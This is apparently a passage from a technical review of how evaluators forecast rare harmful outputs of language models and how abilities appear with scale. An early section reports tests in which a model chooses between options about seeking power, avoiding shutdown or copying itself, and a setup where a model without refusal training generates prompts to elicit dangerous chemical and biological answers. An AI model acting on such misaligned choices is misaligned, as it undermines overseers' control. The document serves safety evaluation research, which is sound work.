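The main test used 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and biological agents. For each one, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without refusal training wrote 100,000 prompts meant to draw out the answer, and the researchers discarded prompts that already contained the key word. They tested two Claude chat models and their base models, using sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast results on separate sets of 10,000 to 90,000. A log-normal baseline fitted a bell curve to all the scores in the evaluation set, so typical prompts determined its forecast for extreme ones.

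Another test looked at misaligned choices, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet answering two-option questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. It answered them under up to 100,000 different system prompts (the developer's standing instructions to the model). The table gives the forecasts' average error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a forecast was off by a factor of ten.

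| Quantity forecast | Gumbel-tail method | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk, dangerous substances | 1.67 | 2.37 |
| Behaviour frequency, dangerous substances | 0.80 | 3.66 |
| Aggregate risk, dangerous substances | 1.29 | 2.52 |
| Worst-query risk, misaligned choices | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Behaviour frequency, misaligned choices | 1.05 | 4.10 |

An error of 1.67 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 47. Jones and colleagues report that 72% of the worst-query forecasts for dangerous substances were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. Increasing the number of evaluation prompts from 100 to 1,000 cut the Gumbel-tail method's average error from 2.0 to 1.3, while the baseline's fell only from 2.4 to 2.3.

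The errors for misaligned choices are small partly because some system prompts give the misaligned option a high probability, which leaves little room for a large error. When no system prompt in the evaluation set raised that probability above 0.5, the error was 0.19, compared with 0.28 for the baseline.

For safety, a forecast that is too low is more dangerous than one that is too high. On dangerous substances, the Gumbel-tail method underestimated the worst-query risk 34% of the time, and the baseline did so 72% of the time. Jones and colleagues consider a method unbiased if it underestimates 50% of the time. But even the exact value of Qₚ(n) would be too low about 63% of the time, because the chance that at least one of n prompts exceeds it is 1 − (1 − 1/n)^n. By either standard, the Gumbel-tail forecasts were usually too high.

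Jones and colleagues also used the forecasts to decide which of two models should write test prompts when one cost 10 to 100 times as much per prompt. Choosing by forecast gave the better option in 63% of 223 settings, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that won more often. Where the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, choosing by forecast gave the better one 79% of the time.

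### Exact outputs, keywords and repeated sampling

The forecast is only as good as the elicitation probabilities that go into it. Jones and colleagues measured them in three ways:

| Measurement | Needs log-probabilities | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of one exact harmful sentence | Yes | Misses every other wording |
| Probability of the key word, given the start of that sentence | Yes | Assumes that the attacker can write the start of the reply |
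| Share of sampled replies that contain the key word | No | Needs many samples per prompt |

Forced scoring gives the exact-sentence and key-word probabilities in one pass per prompt, which made it practical to check forecasts against 100,000 prompts per question. But a forecast based on the exact sentence predicts only how often that sentence will appear, and the harm may occur far more often. Key-word probabilities are higher, and Jones and colleagues used them to forecast how often behaviours occur.

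The repeated-sampling test used 10,000 prompts on Claude 3.5 Haiku, with 100 replies sampled for most prompts and up to 500 where successes were scarce. The deployment sets were smaller in this test, at 1,000 to 10,000 prompts. Forecasts of worst-query risk had an average error of 0.17 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.47 for reusing the highest probability in the evaluation set. When that highest probability was below 0.5 but the true deployment maximum was above 0.5, the forecast also exceeded 0.5 in 75% of cases.

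This is the most realistic of the three measurements, and it shows that the method can work without log-probabilities. But 100 replies are too few to measure an elicitation probability far below 1%, so the approach requires at least ten prompts that already succeed occasionally. In the example with probabilities of 10^-6 and 10^-4, nearly every prompt would have scored zero, leaving no line to fit.

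Angell and colleagues criticise relying on a fixed sentence and instead estimate the probability of any harmful reply. They sample from a version of the model steered towards harmful replies, then reweight the results by importance sampling. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling, but it requires the model's weights. They also used 30% of their reworded requests to predict the worst case among the other 70%, and the predictions were good. This was a much shorter extrapolation than those Jones and colleagues attempted, because the second set was little more than twice the size of the first.

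### When the highest scores leave the line

Ten points are few for a forecast that extrapolates this far. If the one-in-1,000 prompt in the worked example had a probability three times higher or lower than 10^-4, and the one-in-100 prompt stayed the same, the forecast for the one-in-100,000 prompt would range from 0.003 to 0.061. A single unusual prompt near the top of the evaluation set can shift the forecast by about this much.

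Schwarzer and Niekum separate the forecast error into several parts. Sampling noise has the same distribution for every model, apart from its scale. With ten points, it raises the forecast on average, which is consistent with the overestimates in the original experiments. Curvature can raise or lower the forecast, depending on whether the scores of rarer prompts rise more quickly or more slowly than a straight line. The most serious error occurs when the evaluation set lacks a kind of prompt. If one prompt in 20,000 uses an especially effective trick, a set of 1,000 prompts has a 95% chance of containing none, while a deployment of 90,000 will almost certainly contain several. The ten highest scores then describe only the ordinary prompts, and no forecasting method can infer the missing kind from them.

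Schwarzer and Niekum tested the forecast on real prompts, using conversations with a toxicity label from WildChat, a collection of user chats. They scored each prompt by the probability that the model's reply began with an offensive word. The forecast was too low, and so understated the risk, for all eleven models, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. These results are stronger evidence about natural use than the original tests, in which a single model wrote all the prompts from one template, but they cover only one dataset and one rather narrow behaviour.

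One proposed method fine-tunes the model until its highest scores lie closer to the line used for the forecast. A version of this training designed to change the model as little as possible reduced the squared error on new sets of WildChat prompts by a factor of 3.2. But the training requires scores for as many prompts as a deployment would contain, so it is useful mainly for developers who make many forecasts.

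All of these forecasts also depend on users continuing to send the same kinds of prompts. An attacker who studies a model after its release will send different ones, and Jones and colleagues did not test for such a shift. They also did not check forecasts for deployments more than a thousand times the size of the evaluation set, because that would have required measuring millions or billions of prompts.

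### Estimating the share of rare prompts directly

Extrapolation is unnecessary if the evaluator can find the rare prompts and work out how common they are. Wu and Hilton call this low-probability estimation. The evaluator specifies a distribution of prompts exactly and estimates how often a prompt drawn from it will make the model produce a given output. In their experiments the model decodes greedily, so whether it produces the target token depends only on the prompt.

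The experiments used small language models with one, two or four layers, and prompts made of randomly drawn tokens, such as hexadecimal characters or fragments of Python code. Running each model on 2^32 prompts, about 4.3 billion, established the true probabilities. Each estimation method then had only 2^16, or 65,536, model runs to estimate probabilities between 10^-9 and 10^-5.

Plain sampling is nearly useless at this budget. For a target with a probability of 10^-7, it gives an estimate of zero 99.3% of the time. In nearly all the remaining runs, it finds one success and gives an estimate of 1.5 × 10^-5, about 150 times too high.

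Two of Wu and Hilton's methods use importance sampling over prompts. One uses gradients to find which tokens in the prompt raise the target's logit, then draws those tokens more often. The other changes a prompt one token at a time in a random walk that favours prompts with a high target logit. Both weight the samples to correct for the changed distribution, as in importance sampling over reasoning traces. But if the search never finds a prompt that produces the target, the estimate is still zero.

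Another method, quadratic logit decomposition, estimates the probability without finding such a prompt. It records the model's final activations for random prompts, splits each into two uncorrelated parts, and combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 real activations into 4.3 billion artificial ones. Suppose the target appears only when both parts are unusual, and each is unusual in one prompt out of 10,000. A sample of 65,536 prompts will contain about seven examples of each, but almost certainly none with both. Recombination produces about 43 artificial activations with both, giving the correct estimate of 10^-8. If the two parts tend to be unusual together, however, the estimate will be too low.

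In Wu and Hilton's tests, importance sampling was the most accurate method, followed by recombination. They think methods that don't search for inputs producing the rare output could still be useful, and give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Nobody could find an input that produces a chosen hash, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the output as random.

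### Splitting a rare event into levels

Parulekar and Liu address the problem of zero estimates in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*. They define a score for each activation, the target token's logit minus the highest logit of any other token. The model writes the target when the score is above zero. Instead of waiting for that to happen, they set a series of rising levels, L₁ to L_K, with the last one at zero, and multiply the chances of getting from each level to the next:

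P(score ≥ 0) = P(score ≥ L₁) × P(score ≥ L₂ | score ≥ L₁) × … × P(score ≥ 0 | score ≥ L_K₋₁)

The procedure works as follows:

1. Record the activations for a large sample of random prompts, fit a distribution to them, and start with 2,000 of them.
2. Set the next level so that 40% of the activations exceed it, and discard the rest.
3. Copy the survivors until there are 2,000 again.
4. Move each copy in small random steps that follow the fitted distribution, rejecting any step that would take it below the level.
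5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the level reaches zero, then multiply the shares that survived.

Each step has a probability of about 0.4, which 2,000 activations are enough to measure well, and about 18 such steps reach a probability of 10^-7. The milestone method for agents also multiplies conditional probabilities, but here the levels are points on a single scale, so no success can bypass them.

The method's main weakness is that its estimates depend on the choice of fitted distribution. Parulekar and Liu chose one that allows for extreme values. When they replaced it with a normal distribution in one small test, the share of estimates that were at least a thousand times too low rose from 8% to 92%. The random steps may also produce activations that no real prompt would.

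### The cost of an estimate that is too low

Which of these methods is best depends on how the evaluator scores their errors. Squared error is unsuitable, because an estimate of 10^-5 for a true probability of 10^-9 would look almost perfect. Wu and Hilton used the Itakura–Saito loss instead:

loss = r − ln r − 1

Here r is the true probability divided by the estimate. An estimate ten times too high has a loss of 1.4, and one ten times too low has a loss of 6.7. At a factor of 1,000, the losses are 5.9 and 992. An estimate of zero has an infinite loss, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's results with a fitted formula before scoring them. Fitting the formula requires the true probabilities, which an evaluator would not have in practice.

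Parulekar and Liu propose a more general loss. For a true probability t and an estimate e, it is

loss = ∫ₜᵉ (x − t) / (x + ε)^α dx

The small constant ε keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero, and α sets how heavily the loss penalizes underestimates relative to overestimates. They multiply each loss by t^(α−2) so that the same relative error counts about equally at every level of rarity. Ignoring ε, overestimating and underestimating by the same factor give the same loss when α is 1.5, and α = 2 gives the Itakura–Saito loss. The table shows the average losses for the four-layer model.

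| Method | Equal costs (α = 1.5) | Underestimates cost more (α = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling with a random walk | 380 | 279,000 |
| Importance sampling with token gradients | 707 | 538,000 |
| Recombined activations | 47 | 857 |
| Splitting into levels | 28 | 4,547 |

Importance sampling did far worse here than in Wu and Hilton's comparison, probably because its many zero estimates now counted in full. Parulekar and Liu had also fixed a bug in the recombination code. Recombination tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest targets, while splitting's estimates are closer to the truth on average but vary more. Splitting therefore did better when overestimates and underestimates were penalized equally, and recombination did better when underestimates were penalized more.

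The results at equal compute are less certain than they appear in the table. A target with a probability of 10^-9 appeared only about four times in the 4.3 billion reference prompts, so its estimated probability is uncertain by about 48%. After Parulekar and Liu removed the least certain targets, splitting no longer beat recombination in every model.

They suggest that a method that tends to overestimate may be preferable for auditing a catastrophic risk. Schwarzer and Niekum argue against relying on such a bias in forecasts, because its size varies with the data and the model. A developer can instead add a safety margin to an accurate forecast. This is better if the developer knows how large the errors usually are, but nobody has measured the errors of these direct methods on large models.

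### Access to the model

Wu and Hilton's methods and Parulekar and Liu's splitting method need white-box access because they use gradients or activations. The steering that Angell and colleagues use also needs it. The Gumbel-tail method needs only grey-box access if the evaluator can obtain log-probabilities for a supplied answer, and only black-box access if the evaluator samples replies.

Splitting can also work with black-box access. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) applied it to GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with reply length as the score. The paper estimated how often a prompt would make the model generate at least 20,000 tokens, which wastes money and computing power. For Claude at its high reasoning setting, the top tenth of 1,000 random prompts produced at least 878 tokens. Among new prompts similar to these, the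 top tenth produced at least 1,719 tokens, and in the next round the top tenth produced at least 8,118. In the final round, 33.5% of prompts reached 20,000 tokens, so the estimate was 0.1³ × 0.335, or 3.35 × 10^-4. The process took 3,700 replies, in which plain sampling would have found about one success on average.

A program assembled the prompts, each about 40 tokens long, from random numbers with the help of a small open model, so the result does not measure how often real users would see such replies. For one of the open models tested, NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano 9B, changing the model that helped assemble the prompts lowered the estimate from 0.545 to 0.009.

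Reply length suits this method because it increases gradually, so the evaluator can tell which failed prompts came closest. If a reply can only be right or wrong, the evaluator can't rank the failures from the replies alone, and the method has no intermediate levels to use. The log-probability of a correct answer could provide those levels.

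## Why abilities can seem to appear suddenly

In the early 2020s, researchers noticed that large language models could sometimes do tasks on which every smaller model had scored no better than chance. They called such abilities emergent. This raised a safety concern, because a developer might train a model with a dangerous ability that had not shown up in tests of earlier models. The dispute that followed is partly about log-probabilities. If a correct answer becomes steadily more likely as models grow, the ability is less sudden than it looks from the scores.

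### Flat scores followed by a jump

Many of the examples came from BIG-bench, a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 tests that appeared in 2022. One test covers three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) reports that GPT-3 models scored close to zero on it until they reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models until they reached 68 billion. On Word in Context, a test of word meaning, even the largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than guessing. GPT-3's developers suspected that its architecture or training objective was the cause. But Google's PaLM, which has the same general design and 540 billion parameters, later scored above chance.

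Wei and colleagues define an emergent ability as one that is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. The BIG-bench paper measures how sudden a rise is with a score called breakthroughness:

breakthroughness = (highest result − lowest result) / √(median squared change between neighbouring sizes)

If five models of increasing size score 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40%, the breakthroughness is 40/10 = 4. If they score 2, 3, 2, 3 and 40%, the breakthroughness is 38/1 = 38.

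Wei and colleagues also measured the average log-probability of the correct answers on six BIG-bench tasks where LaMDA had improved suddenly. It rose with model size even among models with up to 27 billion parameters, whose scores were near chance. The data used to argue that abilities appear suddenly therefore also contained evidence of gradual progress.

That evidence is weaker for the three multiple-choice tasks, because the log-probabilities of the wrong answers rose too. Larger models gave less extreme probabilities, which raises the average log-probability of every option. Suppose a model knows nothing about a set of two-option questions and gives a random option in each a probability of 0.99. The right option's average log-probability is −2.31. If a larger model also knows nothing but gives its guess a probability of only 0.6, the average is −0.71. Both models score 50%. In the three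 tasks, the right answers gained probability relative to the wrong ones only around the model size at which scores rose.

### How scoring can create a jump

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of the reported jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. By the chain rule, if the model gets each of an answer's L tokens right with probability p, the chance that the whole answer is right is

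exact match ≈ p^L

Taking logarithms gives ln(exact match) ≈ L × ln p, so when ln p rises steadily, the logarithm of the score does too. Benchmarks usually report the score itself, which does not rise steadily. The table shows an example for a ten-token answer.

| p | ln p | Average number of wrong tokens | Exact match | Chance that a 100-question test records no success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.69 | 5 | 0.1% | 91% |
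| 0.7 | −0.36 | 3 | 2.8% | 6% |
| 0.9 | −0.11 | 1 | 35% | near 0 |
| 0.95 | −0.05 | 0.5 | 60% | near 0 |

For a 10-token answer, raising the probability p of getting each token right from 0.5 to 0.7 adds less than three percentage points to the exact-match score. Raising p from 0.7 to 0.9 adds 32. The rise comes later for longer answers. With 50 tokens, a p of 0.9 still gives an exact-match score of only 0.5%.

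To connect this with model size, Schaeffer and colleagues assume that −ln p falls as a power of the number of parameters, N, as the average loss on ordinary text often does. With constants c > 0 and α < 0, this gives

exact match ≈ exp[−L × (N/c)^α]

The curve has no break, but it can look like a flat line followed by a jump when researchers test only a few model sizes. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that real tokens are neither independent nor equally hard, so the formula gives only the curve's general shape.

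Multiple-choice scoring can create a jump even when the answer is a single letter. The model gets full credit if the right option has the highest probability and no credit otherwise. If the right option's probability rises from 0.20 to 0.24 to 0.28 while the leading wrong option stays at 0.26, the score stays at 0 for the first two values and then jumps to 1.

Too few test questions can also hide early progress. In the table, the model with a p of 0.5 answers one question in a thousand correctly, which is below the detection limit of a 100-question test. Having few large models to test has a similar effect. The two largest GPT-3 models that Schaeffer and colleagues could test had 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, so any gradual improvement between those sizes would have looked like a single step.

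### Rescoring the same answers

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on four GPT-3 models, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Exact-match accuracy rose sharply with model size when the answer had four or five digits. They then scored the same outputs by token edit distance, which counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to reach the right answer. By this measure, performance improved smoothly with model size. When they added more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance on exact match. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as p^L predicts.

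The outputs stayed the same, so this is good evidence that the scoring exaggerated the jump. It is weaker evidence that the models learned arithmetic gradually, because edit distance gives credit for each correct digit, and a model can get the last digit of a sum right without knowing how to carry.

Most other model families were closed to outsiders, so Schaeffer and colleagues used published BIG-bench results. The jumps that Wei had labelled emergent appeared under only four of 39 metrics, and exact match and multiple-choice accuracy accounted for more than 92% of them. Those two metrics would account for most jumps anyway if most tasks used them, so a second test is more informative. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored multiple-choice tasks on which LaMDA's performance had jumped, the jumps disappeared under the Brier score, which for two options is the squared gap between 1 and the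 probability of the right option.

Researchers also created jumps on purpose. Small networks improved steadily at labelling handwritten characters, but the ability seemed to appear suddenly when the networks got credit only for labelling several characters in a row correctly. Other apparent jumps could be due to chance. BIG-bench has at least 220 tasks, and with about 40 metrics per task and about ten model families, there are some 88,000 combinations. A few of these would probably show a sudden jump even if nothing unusual had happened.

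Wei and colleagues had already considered whether the metric explains the jump and called that explanation incomplete. On three tasks with written answers, they found the same jump under metrics that give partial credit, such as BLEU and ROUGE, which count overlapping words and phrases. Schaeffer and colleagues showed in simulations that these metrics also change sharply when the error rate per token changes slightly, so partial credit does not guarantee a smooth curve. BLEU, for instance, is zero if the output shares no four-word sequence with the reference answer.

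Schaeffer and colleagues limit their conclusion to some of the abilities reported earlier, and state that language models may still have emergent abilities.

### Log-probability rises before accuracy

The same gap appears within a single training run. Billa (2026), in *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, trained models with 405,000 to 151 million parameters on eight tasks, including copying, sorting and multiplication, each at three levels of difficulty. Billa saved up to 256 copies of each model during training and compared two milestones. The first was an accuracy of at least 50%, and the second was when the average log-probability per token of the correct answer passed the midpoint between its first and final values. Each had to hold for three saved copies in a row.

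On every task, log-probability reached its midpoint 3 to 15 times earlier in training than accuracy reached 50%. At that midpoint, accuracy was typically between 0% and 15%.

A rough calculation shows why the gap is so large. The models choose among 41 characters, so an untrained model gives each a probability of about 1/41, a log-probability of −3.71. If training brings the log-probability close to 0, then halfway there it is about −1.86, a probability of 0.16 per character. At that point, the model would get a three-character answer right only 0.4% of the time. Some of the early progress may not come from learning the task. A model that has learned only that the answers consist of digits gives each digit a probability of 0.1, which moves the log-probability 38% of the way from −3.71 to 0.

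Billa therefore did not count the midpoint as acquiring the ability, since the model could not yet do the task. An accuracy of 50% has a plain meaning: the model succeeds at least as often as it fails. A stricter threshold for log-probability agrees better with accuracy:

| Log-probability's progress from first to final value | Typical accuracy |
|---|---|
| 25% | 0–10% |
| 50% | 0–15% |
| 75% | 30–65% |
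| 90% | 50–90% |

These thresholds are of little use for forecasting, because the final value is unknown until training ends. An evaluator can still track the log-probability as it rises, and can score matched wrong answers to check that the model is learning more than the answer format.

### Jumps that better scoring does not remove

Some tasks require a minimum number of layers, the successive stages of calculation in a network. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (Muşat, 2024) studies chains of references such as "a = 3. b = a. c = b. c = ?" and proves that a chain of D steps needs at least log₃(2D) layers, because each layer can at most triple the number of linked items a position has gathered. A five-step chain needs at least three layers, since log₃(10) is about 2.1. The proof makes the simplifying assumptions that a position can consult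 another only if they already share some information, and that it then retrieves everything stored there.

In Muşat's experiments, later steps in the chain required more layers. But when the training target contained only the final answer, all 64 models failed on three-step chains, whether they had one layer or eight. Models learned these chains only when the target also included the intermediate steps.

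The result shows that a larger model can have an ability that a smaller one of the same design cannot learn, and Muşat calls it a very strong counterargument to the claim that emergence is a mirage. But for a model with 30 layers, the bound rules out only chains of more than about 100 trillion steps, so it cannot by itself explain the jumps in models like GPT-3. A model also needs fewer layers if it writes down each intermediate value, because it can then solve the chain one step at a time.

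Chance during training produces another kind of jump. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained 200 small models of each size on addition, varying only the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the training data. The models were trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the runs split into two groups, one that mostly succeeded and one that mostly failed. The share of successful runs grew gradually with model size.

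Developers usually train only one model of each size, which hides gradual increases in the chance that a training run produces an ability. Suppose 20% of runs succeed at one size, 45% at the next and 70% at the third. A researcher with one run per size might see two failures and then a success, and conclude that the ability first appears at the third size. With a different random seed, the run at the first size might have succeeded.

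The split remained when Zhao and colleagues measured the loss on the worst token in each answer, which changes continuously with the model's probabilities, so it did not depend on strict scoring. There was also a true threshold, since no run succeeded in models with too few layers or too few attention heads, the components that determine which earlier tokens the model draws on. Successful runs first appeared at three layers when the researchers varied depth and at two heads per layer when they varied width, well below the sizes at which most runs succeeded.

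Retraining large models hundreds of times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues made 80 copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B and reset the last attention layer and the output layer of each with a different seed. They trained each copy on news articles mixed with questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. When these questions made up 10% of the data, some copies scored near 0% and others at or above the guessing rate of 25%, and the losses also formed separate clusters. But the failing copies had not learned to reply in the required format, so the experiment is better evidence about learning a format than about acquiring knowledge.

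*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen et al., 2026) found similar randomness in ordinary language models. It examined ten training runs of Pythia at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. One task was to complete the second copy of a string that the model had just read. All ten runs at each of the two largest sizes learned to do this, but at different points in training, and some smaller models never did. The probability of the correct token stayed very low and then rose abruptly between one checkpoint and the next.

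They traced the change to the models' attention patterns. When they took the patterns of up to 16 heads from the copy that could do the task and inserted them into the copy just before it, they recovered most of the missing performance. This is strong evidence that the change in attention caused the jump, at least for simple tasks in models this small.

However, Baherwani and colleagues plotted the probability itself, and a rise from 10^-6 to 10^-3 would be invisible on such a plot. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) measured a related skill on a logarithmic scale. Its measure, copy advantage, is how much better a model predicts random text when that text repeats. In Pythia, copy advantage was 0.022 natural-log units after about 1 billion training tokens and 9.7 at the next saved copy, after about 2 billion. An advantage of 9.7 corresponds to a factor of about 16,000 in a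 token's probability. Log-probabilities can therefore also jump, although the saved copies are too far apart to show how fast this jump happened.

### Internal changes before the output improves

A model's hidden states may show signs of an ability before its output does. Billa trained probes to read the correct answer from the hidden states. In the last saved copy of the model before accuracy settled above 50%, the probes got between 70% and 99% of the answer's tokens right. This comparison exaggerates the hidden progress, because the model had to get the whole answer right while the probes got credit for each token. On one task, comparing two numbers, probes scored well even when the model's weights were random.

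Billa also measured how many dimensions the hidden states effectively used. This number fell sharply within the first 1,000 steps of training and then recovered, and accuracy on the hard tasks rose only afterwards. In the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, the collapse and recovery came about 49,000 steps before the model began to solve a set of logic puzzles. But the 410-million-parameter Pythia model went through the same collapse and recovery and never mastered the puzzles, with accuracy peaking at 28% and falling back to 4%. The pattern is therefore not a reliable sign that an ability will appear.

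### Forecasting a jump in a single training run

Howe tested whether a more specific internal sign could predict when a model would develop induction, the ability to notice that a passage is repeating and continue it as before. Earlier research had found that a previous-token head, an attention head that attends to the token just before the current one, tends to form before induction appears.

Howe trained 30 two-layer models on an artificial language, using the same settings but different random seeds. Howe counted induction as present once a model's copy advantage reached 2 natural-log units, which happened between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The rule triggered an alarm when a score for the previous-token head reached 0.10.

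The alarm came a median of 975 steps before induction appeared, about 15% of the training up to that point. Runs with earlier alarms almost always acquired induction earlier, with a rank correlation of 0.977. A threshold on the training loss, chosen with hindsight, ranked the runs equally well but gave only 50 steps of warning. Howe used half the runs to set a forecast interval 300 steps wide, which contained the true step in all 15 remaining runs. Always predicting step 6,525 would have been wrong by at most 875 steps, so the forecast improved on an already narrow range.

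The small early gains in copy advantage did not predict when the ability would appear (rank correlation −0.03). The first rise in likelihood may therefore be of little use for predicting that timing.

A forecasting rule should also not raise false alarms when the ability will never appear. Howe trained ten models on text without repetition, where induction does not help, and five models with a single layer, which cannot perform induction. The rule raised no false alarms. Howe then designed a language in which looking at the previous token was useful for reasons other than induction. There, the rule raised false alarms in all ten models that could not learn induction. Requiring a small rise in copy advantage at the same time as the head's signal removed these false alarms, and the revised rule gave a median warning of 1,900 steps in ten models that did learn induction.

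This combined rule raised no false alarms in the 33 control runs. Its false-alarm rate on similar models could still be as high as about 9%, by the calculation used earlier for runs of failures.

Howe also fixed the forecasts in advance and tried them under new conditions:

| New condition | Forecast for the step at which induction appears | Correct forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Wider model, less repetition | 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm | 10 of 10 |
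| Different artificial language | 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm | 9 of 10 |
| Different learning rate | 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm step | 5 of 5 |

The last forecast has a different form because Howe had found that halving either the learning rate or the batch size more than doubled the gap between alarm and ability. The ratio of the two times was more stable, with the alarm coming at a median of 84% of the time to induction across 80 runs. However, the last test was easier to pass because the forecast for an alarm at step 5,500 would cover 1,375 steps instead of 300.

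These tests are unusually careful, but they cover only one simple ability with a known precursor, in two-layer models. Nobody knows the precursors of most dangerous abilities. Developers also train too few of the largest models to calibrate such a rule, and they have no matching models in which the ability cannot form.

### Which claims conflict

The same set of outputs can produce both the sudden rises in accuracy that Wei and colleagues report and the smooth curves that Schaeffer and colleagues report, so the two results are compatible. But Wei and colleagues say that extrapolating from smaller models could not have revealed these abilities, while Schaeffer and colleagues think that it often could, given a suitable metric and enough test questions. The likelihood data from LaMDA do not settle this disagreement, because they show that the models were improving but not the model size at which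 accuracy would rise. Forecasts across model sizes address that question directly.

Studies also disagree on whether a continuous metric always makes a jump disappear. The separate clusters of losses in Zhao and colleagues' experiments and the leap in Pythia's copy advantage are counterexamples, though so far mainly for simple skills in small models. These results are compatible with the smooth averages that other researchers report, because if a thousand questions each jump at a different point in training, their average log-probability rises smoothly. Baherwani and colleagues found that even examples of the same task became solvable at different points. An evaluator who wants to know whether progress is gradual therefore has to look at individual questions as well as the average.

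Researchers also disagree about what "emergent" means. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, argue that an abrupt curve is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence. In their view, the best evidence is a compact internal mechanism that explains the ability, and researchers have yet to look for one behind most of the 137 abilities that Wei and colleagues catalogued. This standard would help explain how models learn, but evaluators could not use it to determine when a model becomes dangerous.

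## Predicting a larger model's success rate from likelihood trends

Developers usually train several small models before a large one. If the small models' results follow a regular trend, developers can extend it to predict the large model's abilities before paying to train it. This works well for a model's average loss on ordinary text, which falls steadily as a power of training compute. Training compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), is roughly six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training tokens. Accuracy on a particular test is harder to predict, because the small models may all score near chance. The log-probability of the correct answer often improves even then, so many forecasters use it as an intermediate step in predicting accuracy.

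### From compute to log-probability to accuracy

The first step fits a power law to the small models:

L(C) = A / C^α

Here L is the negative log-probability of the correct answer, averaged over the questions, C is the compute, and A and α are fitted constants. The second step converts L into accuracy with an S-shaped curve, the logistic function:

accuracy = b + a / (1 + exp[k(L − L₀)])

The constant b is the accuracy of a model that guesses, and a + b is the highest accuracy a model can reach. L₀ is the value of L at which accuracy is halfway between the two, and k sets how steep the curve is.

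Suppose a developer has tested four small models on four-option questions. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies L by 0.8, so α is about 0.097. An S-curve with a = 0.75, b = 0.25, k = 4 and L₀ = 1.2 matches the four accuracies. The last column of the table shows a different curve, with k = 3 and L₀ = 0.93.

| Training compute (FLOP) | L | Accuracy on the fitted curve | Accuracy on the other curve |
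|---|---|---|---|
| 10^18 (measured) | 2.50 | 25.4% | 25.7% |
| 10^19 (measured) | 2.00 | 27.9% | 27.9% |
| 10^20 (measured) | 1.60 | 37.6% | 33.9% |
| 10^21 (measured) | 1.28 | 56.6% | 44.6% |
| 10^23 (forecast) | 0.82 | 86.6% | 68.9% |

With all four models, the developer can rule out the second curve and forecast 87%. With only the two smallest, the developer can't tell the curves apart, because they differ by at most 0.3 percentage points and the standard error on a 1,000-question test is 1.4 points. Yet their forecasts differ by 18 points. Models near chance can therefore be enough for the first step, but the second step requires at least one model that has begun to succeed. Without one, the developer can't find out how high the log-probability must be before accuracy rises sharply.

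Errors in the first step also carry over into the second. Near the middle of the fitted curve, an error of 0.1 in L changes the predicted accuracy by about 7.5 points.

OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 made such forecasts prominent, although it predicted success rates directly from compute. According to *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025), the negative logarithm of the pass rate on a subset of HumanEval fell as a power law in compute. OpenAI fitted this trend to smaller models and correctly predicted GPT-4's result over about three orders of magnitude of compute. It also sorted the problems by difficulty and made a separate forecast for each group. Larger models did worse on some individual problems, even though the average improved smoothly.

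Meta used the two-step method for its Llama 3 models in 2024. It related compute to a normalized log-probability of the correct option in multiple-choice tests, then used an S-curve to predict accuracy from that log-probability (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025, *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*).

*How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) applies this method to CORE, a collection of tests, fitting a separate power law and S-curve for each of 17 tasks. For a model trained with 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP, the forecast score was 0.3837 and the measured score was 0.3865. These are very close, but errors on individual tasks can cancel out when the 17 scores are averaged.

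### Sampling until the first success

Forecasters can also measure such a trend without log-probabilities. PassUntil samples answers to a question until r of them succeed, where r is one or two, and estimates the success rate as r/K, where K is the number of samples needed. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* limited sampling to 10,000 answers per question on HumanEval and 100,000 on the other tests.

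They expected the success rate p to depend on the number of parameters N as

p ≈ exp(−c / N^α)

This is the exact-match curve from the previous section, on which ln(−ln p) is a straight line when plotted against ln N. They trained two series of models with 0.03 to 2.4 billion parameters, one on code alone and one on code and other text. They used the six smaller models in each series to predict the largest model's success rate.

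An average over questions can hide large differences in difficulty. On one HumanEval problem, the success rate rose from 0.4% in the smallest model to 80% in the 1.5-billion-parameter model. On another, it was zero in the three smallest models and reached only 0.8%. The researchers therefore also fitted a separate trend to each question and averaged the forecasts.

| Test and training data | Measured success rate | Forecast from the average | Forecast from separate questions |
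|---|---|---|---|
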